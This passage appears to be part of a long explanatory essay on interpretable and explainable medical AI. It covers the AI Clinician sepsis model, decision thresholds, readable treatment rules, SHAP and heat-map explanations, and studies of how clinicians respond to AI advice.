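A model with the right objective can still be wrong about which treatment achieves it. Ji and colleagues looked for states in which the recommended treatment was rare and unusually aggressive. In one, the patients' measurements were mostly normal. Doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid, about enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The model recommended 848 ml of fluid and a moderate dose of vasopressor.

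The state occurred 632 times in the training data, and doctors had chosen the model's preferred treatment six times. All six patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92%) who received the usual treatment. The model did not account for the small number of patients, so it rated the rare option as better. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time.

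One woman in this state was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced both drugs and were giving her diuretics to remove excess fluid. The model would have restarted fluids and vasopressors, increasing the risk of fluid in her lungs. She went home five days after the operation.

The developers wrote that the AI Clinician does not suggest rare decisions. Their evidence was that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, 5% or fewer had received it. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states with the rarest recommendations in their reconstruction of the model. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of these states, while the model recommended a vasopressor in 87. The published version might have advised differently for this woman, but both versions used the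 same minimum of five cases.

The original paper called the system's decisions clinically interpretable, based on an analysis of which variables best predicted, across all patients, whether the system would recommend each drug. Jeter and colleagues objected that such a ranking does not explain why a particular patient should receive a particular dose, and the developers agreed that it did not make the advice interpretable for an individual patient.

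### Ranking treatments by survival

In *Computer knows best?*, Rosalind McDougall (2019) argued that if judgements about patients' goals are fixed and hidden inside medical AI, medicine risks letting computers decide what is best for patients, as doctors once did. Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked treatment options for people with cancer. Ranking treatments by how long patients survive assumes that patients want a longer life most. Some would rather have fewer months with milder side effects, so a different treatment should rank first for them.

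McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to each patient's treatment goals. She thinks such a system could prompt doctor and patient to discuss what the patient wants, and so could even improve shared decision-making, in which the two choose a treatment together. She leaves open how it would work in a clinic and whether it would avoid the existing difficulties of shared decision-making.

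*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits McDougall's exchange with the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. He thought her argument was flawed because she confused AI in general with machine learning, overlooked how learning from large data sets could make medicine more personal, and failed to distinguish giving advice from making the decision.

The point about personal medicine is only a partial answer, because more data could help a model predict how long this patient would live on each drug, but not how much discomfort she would accept to live another three months. The distinction between advice and decisions is a stronger point, because a doctor and patient can still choose the option ranked fourth. But to choose well, they have to know what the ranking measures. The AI Clinician's developers stated their objective in a scientific paper, but a doctor looking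 at a recommended dose would not see it there. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, makes this problem worse.

### How the same risk can justify opposite advice

Patients' goals and circumstances also matter in everyday prescribing, where nobody is choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one. A standard formula from medical decision analysis shows how. Suppose a patient has a probability p of having a disease. Treating her brings a net benefit B if she has it, and a net harm H, such as side effects, if she does not. On average, treatment does more good than harm when

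p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal at the treatment threshold:

p* = H / (H + B)

The doctor should treat only when the probability is above this threshold. The units of H and B do not matter, because only their ratio affects the result.

Suppose the patient with a sore throat has a 5–10% chance of bacterial infection, and the benefit of antibiotics to an infected patient is four times the harm to an uninfected one (B = 4, H = 1). The threshold is then 1/5, or 20%, so the doctor should withhold antibiotics. If the patient is frail and an untreated infection could put her in hospital, B might be 24. The threshold then falls to 1/25, or 4%, and the same 5–10% risk justifies treatment.

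| | Ordinary patient (H = 1, B = 4) | Frail patient (H = 1, B = 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment threshold | 20% | 4% |
| Average net effect of treating at 5% risk | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Average net effect of treating at 10% risk | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Advice | Withhold | Treat |

Even if the probability were perfectly accurate for both patients, a system that advised both against antibiotics would be wrong about one. The threshold also depends on whose interests count. If the doctor includes the harm that resistant bacteria do to other people, and this doubles H to 2, the frail patient's threshold rises to 7.7%. That is inside the 5–10% range, so the estimate is no longer enough to decide whether to give that patient antibiotics.

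These figures are illustrative, since doctors rarely have exact values for H and B, and the formula leaves out other choices such as ordering a test or waiting a day. The formula still helps doctors interpret a system's advice, because any fixed cut-off implies a ratio of benefit to harm. A cut-off of 20%, for example, implies that the benefit is four times the harm. A doctor who can see the cut-off can ask whether that ratio is right for her patient.

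### Five checks on a recommendation

These cases suggest five things for a clinician to check before accepting a recommendation. The list is not an established clinical standard, and the problem could be divided up in other ways.

| Check | Question | What can reveal a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Right patient | Is this patient like those for whom developers built and tested the system? | Facts about the model: whom the developers included and excluded |
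| Right inputs | Did the system use the facts that matter, with correct values? | Facts about the model: its inputs and their values, compared with the patient |
| Right goal | Does the advice aim at what this patient wants? | Facts about the model: its training objective and cut-offs, compared with the patient's wishes |
| Right options | Did the system consider every reasonable treatment? | The output, if it lists the alternatives; otherwise facts about the model |
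| Credible benefit | Is there good reason to think this treatment will help more than the others? | Outside evidence, such as clinical trials; sometimes facts about the training data |

A doctor can sometimes tell from the output alone that something is wrong. A doctor draining fluid from a patient would probably question advice to give the patient 848 ml more. But the doctor would not know which check had failed, and might not notice if a dose were only slightly too high.

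A dose looks the same whether or not the patient resembles those in the training data. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, give the example of X-ray software that was trained on patients of mixed ages and failed badly on children's wrists, where the growing ends of the bones look different. They suggest adding a second program to warn doctors when a patient is unusual. Such a warning may miss patients like the woman recovering from bypass surgery, who met the study's criteria for sepsis even though her notes describe an uncomplicated recovery.

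Checking the inputs requires a list of what the system used, and the doctor has to notice what is missing from it. The absence of lung cancer is obvious once she looks for it, but a problem with timing is harder to see. The AI Clinician's training data dated laboratory results from when staff took the sample, so the model sometimes had results that the treating doctors had not yet received. It would not have those results at the bedside.

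Developers can easily disclose a model's goal, because they had to write it down to train the model. One short sentence is enough, such as "this dose aims to maximise survival at 90 days" or "this system predicts cost". The clinician then has to compare that goal with the patient's own, which only the patient, or someone who speaks for her, can supply.

A ranked list shows some of the options, but it cannot show treatments that the developers never included. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of AI advice in sepsis, names fluids, vasopressors and diuretics as three main treatments for managing patients' circulation. The AI Clinician's grid has no diuretics, so the system could never have recommended the ones the woman's doctors were giving her. The grid also leaves out treatment of the infection, because including every intervention would have required far more data.

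Credible benefit is the hardest to judge at the bedside, because there is usually no reference answer for a treatment. A predicted survival rate does not help much, since it comes from the same model as the advice. Facts about the data can at least expose a recommendation with little evidence behind it, as the note "six previous patients" would have done if shown beside the 848 ml dose. Establishing that patients do better when doctors follow the advice requires comparing them with patients whose doctors do not have it.

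## Models whose rules a clinician can read

If a model is simple enough to show on the screen, a doctor can look up some of the facts the five checks require. MYCIN's developers had to write its rules by hand, but newer methods can learn readable rules from patient data.

### Point scores, decision lists and additive models

A point score gives each finding a small whole number, adds the numbers up and converts the total into a risk. Physicians have devised hundreds of these scores. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes software that learns them from past records. The software tries whole numbers from −10 to 10 for each item and looks for the set that best fits the records, with a penalty for every item included. One example uses five items, each worth 1 or −1 point, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again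 within three years. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%.

Unlike a point score, a decision list recommends a treatment directly. It is a series of if–then rules that the doctor reads from the top, and the first rule that fits the patient determines the treatment. *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes* (Zhang, Laber and colleagues, 2015) cites an early example for breast cancer, published in 1985. If the patient is 50 or younger and her tumour has a progesterone receptor level of 10 or less, the list recommends chemotherapy alone. Otherwise, it recommends chemotherapy plus the hormone-blocking drug tamoxifen.

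An additive model replaces the points with curves:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability of death. The function g puts that probability on a scale where contributions can be added, usually the logarithm of the odds. The baseline b is the same for everyone, and each curve f converts one input into an increase or decrease in risk. The logistic regression in the sore-throat example is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

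To read a curve, the doctor finds the patient's value on the horizontal axis and reads its contribution off the vertical one. A contribution above zero raises the risk. In the pneumonia model from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), being under 50 contributes about −0.25, being 86 contributes +0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C contributes at least +1. The baseline is about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death. An 86-year-old with that fever, whose other findings contribute nothing, would have a total of at least −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, or a risk of at least about 30%. The model also has terms for certain pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which are shown as heat maps.

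### Learning a treatment list from patient data

To choose the best list, researchers have to estimate how patients would have fared under each candidate, although each patient received only one treatment. Zhang and colleagues begin with a statistical model that predicts each patient's outcome under the treatment the list would assign. If the patient really did receive that treatment, they correct the prediction with what happened:

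estimated outcome = ŷ + (y − ŷ) / w

Here ŷ is the predicted outcome, y is the actual outcome, and w is the probability that a patient like this would receive that treatment. Suppose the model predicted a score of 60, the patient scored 70, and half of similar patients got the treatment. The estimate is 60 + 10/0.5 = 80. The ten-point difference is doubled because the patient also represents a similar patient who was treated differently. For patients who received some other treatment, the estimate is just ŷ. The list's estimated value is the average of these estimates over all patients.

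An algorithm then builds the list one rule at a time. It tries every first rule that uses at most two patient characteristics and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. It adds each later rule in the same way, and stops when another rule would raise the estimated value too little to distinguish from chance, or when the list reaches ten rules.

Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Regimes for Treatment Recommendation*, added costs to the objective. Their algorithm maximises

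λ₁ × outcome − λ₂ × cost of tests − λ₃ × cost of treatment

where the λs are weights that the developers choose. They applied it to records of about 60,000 asthma patients who had received either quick-relief drugs or the more expensive long-term controller drugs. A patient with no attack for at least four months scored 100, and one with an attack within two weeks scored 0. The resulting list has six rules. It leaves the most expensive test until the fifth, so only 8% of patients need it. The estimated average outcome was 74.4, compared with 68.3 for the treatments that doctors had chosen and 71.9 for a list built by Zhang and colleagues' method.

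As Lakkaraju and Rudin explain in *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes* (2016), these estimates are unbiased if either the model of outcomes or the model of how doctors chose treatments is correct. The records must also include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. A randomised trial meets this requirement by design, but nobody can verify that ordinary medical records, such as the asthma data, meet it. If doctors gave controller drugs to patients who looked sicker in ways they did not write down, the list's estimated advantage could be false.

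The weights do not appear in the finished list either. A doctor who reads "otherwise, give quick relief" cannot tell whether the algorithm selected that drug because it worked better or cost less.

### A three-rule list for depression

Zhang and colleagues also learned a list from a randomised trial in chronic depression, which compared the antidepressant nefazodone, psychotherapy, and both together. They had complete data on 647 patients, with 50 characteristics for each. The list uses four of them:

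1. If the score for physical symptoms of anxiety is above 1 and the score for slowed thought and movement is above 2, give nefazodone.
2. Otherwise, if the overall anxiety score is above 23 and the sleep disturbance score is above 2, give psychotherapy.
3. Otherwise, give both.

Suppose a patient's four scores, in that order, are 2, 1, 25 and 3. The first rule does not apply to her because her thought and movement are not slow enough. The second does, so the list recommends psychotherapy. If her sleep score were 2 instead of 3, the list would recommend both treatments. Her doctor can see from the list, but not from the recommendation alone, that the advice depends on one point in her sleep score, and may want to ask about her sleep again.

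The list helps with some of the five checks much more than others.

| Check | What the list shows | What the doctor must find out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Right patient | Nothing, since the last rule applies to anyone the first two miss | The trial enrolled people with chronic depression |
| Right inputs | The four scores and their cut-offs | Whether her scores are accurate, and whether something the list ignores matters, such as a bad reaction to nefazodone |
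| Right goal | Nothing | The developers aimed for the lowest depression score |
| Right options | Three treatments | Whether a different drug would suit her better |
| Credible benefit | Nothing | The data came from a randomised trial, but the developers tested the list only on patients from that same trial |

The researchers wanted to reserve the combined treatment, which is expensive and burdensome, for patients who would clearly benefit from it. But the outcome they gave the algorithm was the depression score alone, with nothing subtracted for expense or burden, and the resulting list assigns the combination to every patient the earlier rules don't cover. A doctor could read all three rules without discovering that expense and burden were left out.

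The list also omits the reasons for its rules, as MYCIN did with tetracycline. The researchers suggest that people with slowed thinking may get little from psychotherapy, and they note that nefazodone is associated with disturbed sleep. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the list, and the algorithm found only that the rules were associated with better scores.

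### How a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana and colleagues recount. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A less accurate program learned if–then rules, including the one Broniatowski discusses, that a history of asthma lowered the risk of dying.

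The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home patients like those who had survived because they were admitted. The model predicted the risk of death under the usual care, while the hospital needed to know the risk without it.

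The team concluded that the neural networks had surely learned the same pattern from the same patients. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

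Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, which the original project had not recognised even though it had readable models. The researchers suspect that earlier and more intensive care explains these effects too.

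They could spot these effects because an additive model, unlike a neural network, keeps each input's contribution in a separate curve, which a doctor can compare with what she knows about the disease. The curves are also easy to edit. Developers can delete the asthma curve without shifting the average prediction, because each curve averages zero across the training patients, or they can redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If they redraw it, they have to decide how high to draw it themselves, because the data contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive treatment.

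The curves also exposed problems with the inputs. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, and no recorded rate fell between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered every normal pulse as zero. A hospital that later entered real pulses of 70 or 80 would have been giving the model values absent from its training data.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin argues that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions when a transparent model would do as well, and that one usually would. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in a table of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that the performance of different algorithms on the same data differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped her team correct errors in the data, which improved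 the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. It requires more than 130 pieces of information. She reports that a three-rule list using only age, sex and number of past offences was equally accurate on data from one Florida county.

She offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. Many different models usually fit limited data almost equally well, and if that set of models is large, it probably includes a simple one. This is a conjecture and does not guarantee that a simple model exists for any particular medical problem. She also accepts that simple models can take more computing and expert time to find than a black box.

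The medical comparisons mostly support her, with one clear exception. The first two rows of the table show the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome higher than one who did not. The treatment figures are estimates from existing data.

| Task | Measure | Readable model | Best less readable rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting pneumonia deaths (Caruana and colleagues) | Correct ranking, higher is better | 0.858 | 0.849 |
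| Predicting hospital readmission (Caruana and colleagues) | Correct ranking, higher is better | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Choosing asthma drugs (Lakkaraju and Rudin) | Outcome score, higher is better | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Choosing breast cancer treatment (Zhang and colleagues) | Three-year disease-free survival, higher is better | 65% | 66% |
| Choosing depression treatment (Zhang and colleagues) | Depression score, lower is better | 12.9 | 11.8 |

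The exception is the three-rule depression list. Patients would have ended up about one point less depressed if doctors had instead followed a formula that combined 24 characteristics. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a short list is a poor fit for a disease in which many small influences add up. Their method lost to a rival when the best treatment depended on a sum of four measurements, with an average outcome of 2.89 against 3.37. It beat every rival when the best policy was a short list, averaging 2.78 against 2.54 for the next best.

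The table may favor the readable methods, because the inventors of each method ran the comparisons. The comparisons also date from 2015 and 2016, and either side may have improved since. The pneumonia comparison leaves out the 1990s neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, slightly more than the additive model did. On another pneumonia data set, the networks beat logistic regression by much more, 0.86 to 0.77. All five tasks used measurements and codes from patient records, so the results are weak evidence about systems that interpret scans or free-text notes. Rudin concedes that deep learning has major advantages with images, but she describes networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with typical examples and are about as accurate as ordinary networks.

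Two models can be equally accurate on average and still recommend different treatments for the same patient. In the breast cancer data, the list and the competing model differed by one percentage point in estimated survival, but their recommendations on whether to give tamoxifen differed for 14% of patients.

Rudin also gives reasons other than accuracy for using transparent models. People often have information about a case that the model does not use, and have to work out how far to adjust its prediction. COMPAS does not take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges are unaware of this. With a transparent model they could see the omission, just as a doctor can see that the depression list does not include past treatment. Long lists of inputs also create more chances for typing errors. If staff mistyped 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130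 entries would contain at least one mistake.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well transparent models perform on the same task. A hospital would then at least know how much better the black box performs, if at all. Rudin expects resistance from companies, which can charge for each prediction by a secret model but would struggle to charge for three rules that fit on a card.

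### What readers can still miss

A rule can be easy to read and still have no good justification. In *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2016), Zhang, Laber and colleagues learned a list of treatment rules from a trial of antidepressants in bipolar disorder, in which every patient was already taking a mood stabiliser. The list recommends bupropion for patients with a depression score above 8.625, paroxetine for patients who score 4.875 or less and are not white, and a placebo for everyone else. Any doctor would ask why race is included. The researchers restate the condition in words but do not explain it. It could be a coincidence in the data, or race could be a proxy for something the trial did not measure. The researchers present such lists as a source of hypotheses for further research, not as instructions for treating patients, and on that view a doctor's objection to the race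 condition is part of the research process.

Longer models are also harder to read. The tenth rule in a list applies only to patients whom the previous nine have missed, so a doctor has to keep all ten in mind to know whom it covers. Rudin cites an estimate from psychology that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The hospital readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot examine them all and instead sort the terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top four terms were all counts of previous hospital stays. Sorting helps a doctor understand the prediction, but a mistake like the asthma effect could easily go unnoticed among the rest.

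Even a short model can distract people from its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants in total estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the main design, some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

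People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow its predictions when they were right. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who could not.

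This happened in the first two experiments but not in the third, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. The researchers suspected that the formula had drawn people's attention away from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the formula without the warning again did worse than those who saw only the prediction, but people who saw the formula with the warning did about as well.

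The participants were members of the public pricing homes, and doctors who know their patients may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that software displaying a readable treatment model could ask for the doctor's own plan first, flag unusual patients, and hide the formula until the doctor requests it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do not conclude that transparency is useless. They designed the three-bathroom test after reading the model's formula and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. Like the pneumonia researchers, they found the fault by studying the whole model. Their participants, who saw one apartment at a time, often missed it.

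## Explanations computed for models that cannot be read

A neural network has no short list of rules for a doctor to read, so developers usually explain its outputs by running a second program on the trained model. This program changes or hides parts of a patient's data, or traces the network's internal calculations, and turns the results into a post hoc explanation.

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI* (2022) sorts explanations designed for clinicians into features, examples and rules, each used to answer a different question.

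| Method | Question it answers | What a doctor might see |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each input contribute to this output? | "Blood pressure +0.11, lactate +0.09" |
| Heat map | Which parts of the image affected the output most? | Colour over part of one lung |
| Counterfactual | What change in the patient's data would change the output? | "If the sleep score were 2, the advice would be both treatments" |
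| Similar cases | Which past patients most resemble this one? | Three earlier scans with their diagnoses |
| Local rule | Which of the patient's features are enough to produce this output? | "If age is over 80 and oxygen is low, admit" |

All five questions are about the model. In Broniatowski's terms, these methods explain an output without interpreting it, and the doctor still has to work out whether the treatment suits the patient.

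### How SHAP divides up a dose

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is probably the most widely used of these methods, according to *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025). It is a feature attribution method, which means it gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Its formula comes from game theory, where it divides winnings among players who earned them together. In SHAP, the players are the patient's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its output without any information about her.

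The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a group of inputs that excludes input i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and n is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is the change in output when input i joins the group. The first bracket is a weight, and the sum covers every possible group S, including the empty one. The result equals the average change in output when input i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time.

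Suppose a model uses blood pressure and lactate to recommend a dose of noradrenaline, a common vasopressor. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Doses are in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| What the model knows | Recommended dose |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.10 |
| Blood pressure only | 0.16 |
| Lactate only | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.30 |

If blood pressure comes first, it raises the dose from 0.10 to 0.16, an increase of 0.06. If it comes second, it raises the dose from 0.14 to 0.30, an increase of 0.16, so its average is 0.11. Lactate adds 0.04 when it comes first and 0.14 when it comes second, for an average of 0.09. The two averages sum to 0.20, the total increase in the dose from 0.10 to 0.30.

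Exact shares always add up like this, even if 0.30 is three times the dose of noradrenaline that patients like this one need. They do help the doctor check the inputs. If the display also lists the values, she may notice that the lactate result is from yesterday, or that the model has ignored something important. But she learns nothing from the shares about the goal of the dose, the alternatives, or the evidence that the dose helps.

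The SHAP shares can also mislead a doctor about the model. Blood pressure alone adds 0.06 to the dose, and lactate alone adds 0.04. Another 0.10 appears only when the model has both readings, and SHAP splits it equally between them. A doctor who reads "+0.11" for blood pressure might expect the dose to fall by 0.11 if the model did not use that reading, but it would fall by 0.16.

Most models cannot run with a hidden input left blank, so SHAP programs usually fill the gap with values from other patients and average the outputs. The starting dose of 0.10 is therefore an average for some reference group, and a different group would give different shares. Filling gaps can also create patients who could not exist, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, acknowledge that people can deliberately fool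 SHAP, and recommend keeping such unrealistic patients out of the calculation. The calculation is usually an approximation, because an exact one would require about 281 trillion model outputs for the AI Clinician's 48 variables, compared with four for two inputs.

Clinicians tend to like SHAP. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German cardiovascular professionals three explanations of the same predicted risk that a patient's heart failure would soon worsen. Most preferred SHAP because its graph was easy to understand. They considered the local rules produced by a method called Anchors too superficial.

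Bergomi and colleagues also found that clinicians preferred SHAP, but their results give less reason to think it helps people catch errors. Ten clinicians each judged ten predictions about whether a patient with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed, shown with three kinds of explanation. Half the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be, yet they agreed with 86% on average. If that average covers all 100 judgements, they accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions. The study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, which may not always have been best for the patient. No group saw the predictions without explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations made the clinicians more willing to agree.

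### Heat maps on images

The simplest kind of heat map for an image colours the pixels where a very slight change would most affect the model's score. SmoothGrad makes this map for many copies of the image, each with random noise added, then averages the maps to remove speckle. Grad-CAM works from a late layer of the network, which has already combined pixels into larger patterns, and produces a soft patch of colour over a region. Grad-CAM is the most common method in research with clinicians, appearing in 20 of the 51 studies reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026).

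A heat map shows which areas of an image affected a model's output, but not which features in those areas mattered. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a map that highlights a kidney. The doctor sees a kidney, but the model may have responded to something else in the same place. The researchers think attributions for patient records are easier to check because a glucose level, unlike a pixel, means something by itself.

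Heat maps are also imprecise. In a study described in Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, researchers at Harvard, Stanford and New York University compared seven heat-map methods with human experts at locating signs of ten conditions on X-rays. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the maps consistently did worse than radiologists. A map may miss a diseased area either because the method described the model badly or because the model relied on something outside that area. In the second case, the map is right and the doctor should worry about the model. Comparing maps with radiologists cannot show which explanation is correct.

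### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A doctor could use the three-rule depression list to work out counterfactuals herself, like the one about the sleep score. For a black box, a program has to search for a small change to the patient's data that produces a different output. For scans, a second network can generate an altered image, such as the same chest without the signs of pneumonia.

Counterfactuals are useful when the doctor doubts a measurement. If the advice would stay the same at any plausible lactate level, she doesn't need to repeat the test. Counterfactuals can also expose a bad pattern. Most doctors would be alarmed to read that a patient's predicted risk of death would be higher if she did not have asthma, but they would see this only if somebody thought to ask about asthma or the program happened to try it.

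A counterfactual that says the warning would disappear if a laboratory value were lower describes how the model would respond to a different number. It is easily mistaken for a treatment plan, but a drug that lowers the number may do nothing for the patient's heart. The professionals whom Haas and colleagues interviewed valued counterfactuals because they seemed to suggest what to do, and the researchers caution that using them to choose therapy requires careful limits and interpretation.

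Showing similar past cases comes closer to how doctors already reason. For a treatment recommendation, the display could include earlier patients' treatments and outcomes. But the program can measure similarity only from what is in the record. In the AI Clinician, for example, the woman recovering from bypass surgery shared a patient state with people whose illnesses may have been quite different.

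Showing similar cases can also reinforce the model's mistake. A search for patients like an asthmatic with pneumonia would find other asthmatics, most of whom survived. A doctor might take this as confirmation that the patient could go home, unless the display also showed that the others had been in intensive care.

### Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Doctors cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) describe a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made heat maps for a picture of a bird, using a network trained to classify photographs. Then they replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, until none were left. A map that depends on what the network learned should change a great deal.

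Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM hardly did. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values as it works backward through the network, and Guided GradCAM combines it with Grad-CAM.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it would for a working network. The researchers argue that if an explanation stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, it could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

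The researchers also found that some heat maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and involves no training. The outline of a bird or a lung looks meaningful to a person, which helps explain why a map can look convincing when it has little to do with the model. Another method, integrated gradients, produced maps in which the bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled many of the model's layers. However, the maps' underlying values no longer matched those of the original map when the researchers took into account whether each value was positive or negative.

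*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) accepts that an explanation should depend on the model but disputes some of these results about which methods fail. Its experiments used images containing more than one object, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backprop highlighted that object and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed the test. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Passing such a test therefore rules out one serious fault but does not establish that a map is faithful.

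Methods can also disagree about the same patient, as Cinà and colleagues note. In the noradrenaline example, hiding one input at a time gives blood pressure 0.16 and lactate 0.14. Revealing one at a time, starting from nothing, gives 0.06 and 0.04, and SHAP gives 0.11 and 0.09. All three results are correct, because each method measures something slightly different. Blood pressure ranks first in all three, but with three or more inputs the ranking can change too, and a doctor who sees only one set of numbers would not know.

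Researchers sometimes use an easier test, checking whether the explanation leads to the same output as the model. Bergomi and colleagues report that SHAP did so in all 50 of their cases, and that a method that builds a small decision tree for each patient did so in 48. In the other two, a doctor would have read reasons for the opposite of the model's prediction. Even perfect agreement shows only that the explanation and the model reach the same answer, possibly for different reasons.

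### The argument that explanations give false hope

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanation methods offer false hope for checking a decision about a single patient. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, the methods can help describe how a model behaves in general, but users often cannot tell whether an explanation for one patient is sensible, and they fall back on intuition that the explanation does not justify. For instance, a doctor who sees a cloudy patch of lung highlighted will naturally assume that the model recognised pneumonia there.

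Babic and colleagues made a similar objection in the same year, arguing that an explanation made up afterwards reveals little about the black box but leaves people with the impression that they understand it better. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes the passage in which they call the result "ersatz understanding".

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), argues that any explanation of a black-box model must be unfaithful, or at least that nobody can know it is faithful. If an explanation matched the model completely, people could read the explanation and the model would no longer be a black box. This argument is persuasive about explanations of the whole mechanism, but less so about narrower claims. Anyone can check a counterfactual by entering the changed value and running the model again. If the output changes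 as predicted, the counterfactual is true of the model, even though it describes only a small part of the model's behaviour.

Cinà and colleagues accept many of the criticisms but think explanations are still worth having. They distinguish records from images, and they also argue that explanations help developers, who can discard an implausible model before a clinical trial or discover that a model treats some groups of patients unfairly. Developers can also look for shortcuts, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. They add that doctors could report suspicious explanations so that someone can investigate whether the same fault affects other patients.

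The two sides agree more about developers' use of these tools than their papers' titles suggest. Afroogh and colleagues also consider the tools useful for debugging. The two sides still disagree about using them at the bedside, where a doctor has little time and only one explanation for one patient.

### Clinicians shown a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the bedside claim in a 2023 randomised study of 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read vignettes, which included chest X-rays, about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases without AI, then six with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the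 participants also saw heat maps on the X-rays.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. Researchers had trained it to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and left the lungs largely uncoloured.

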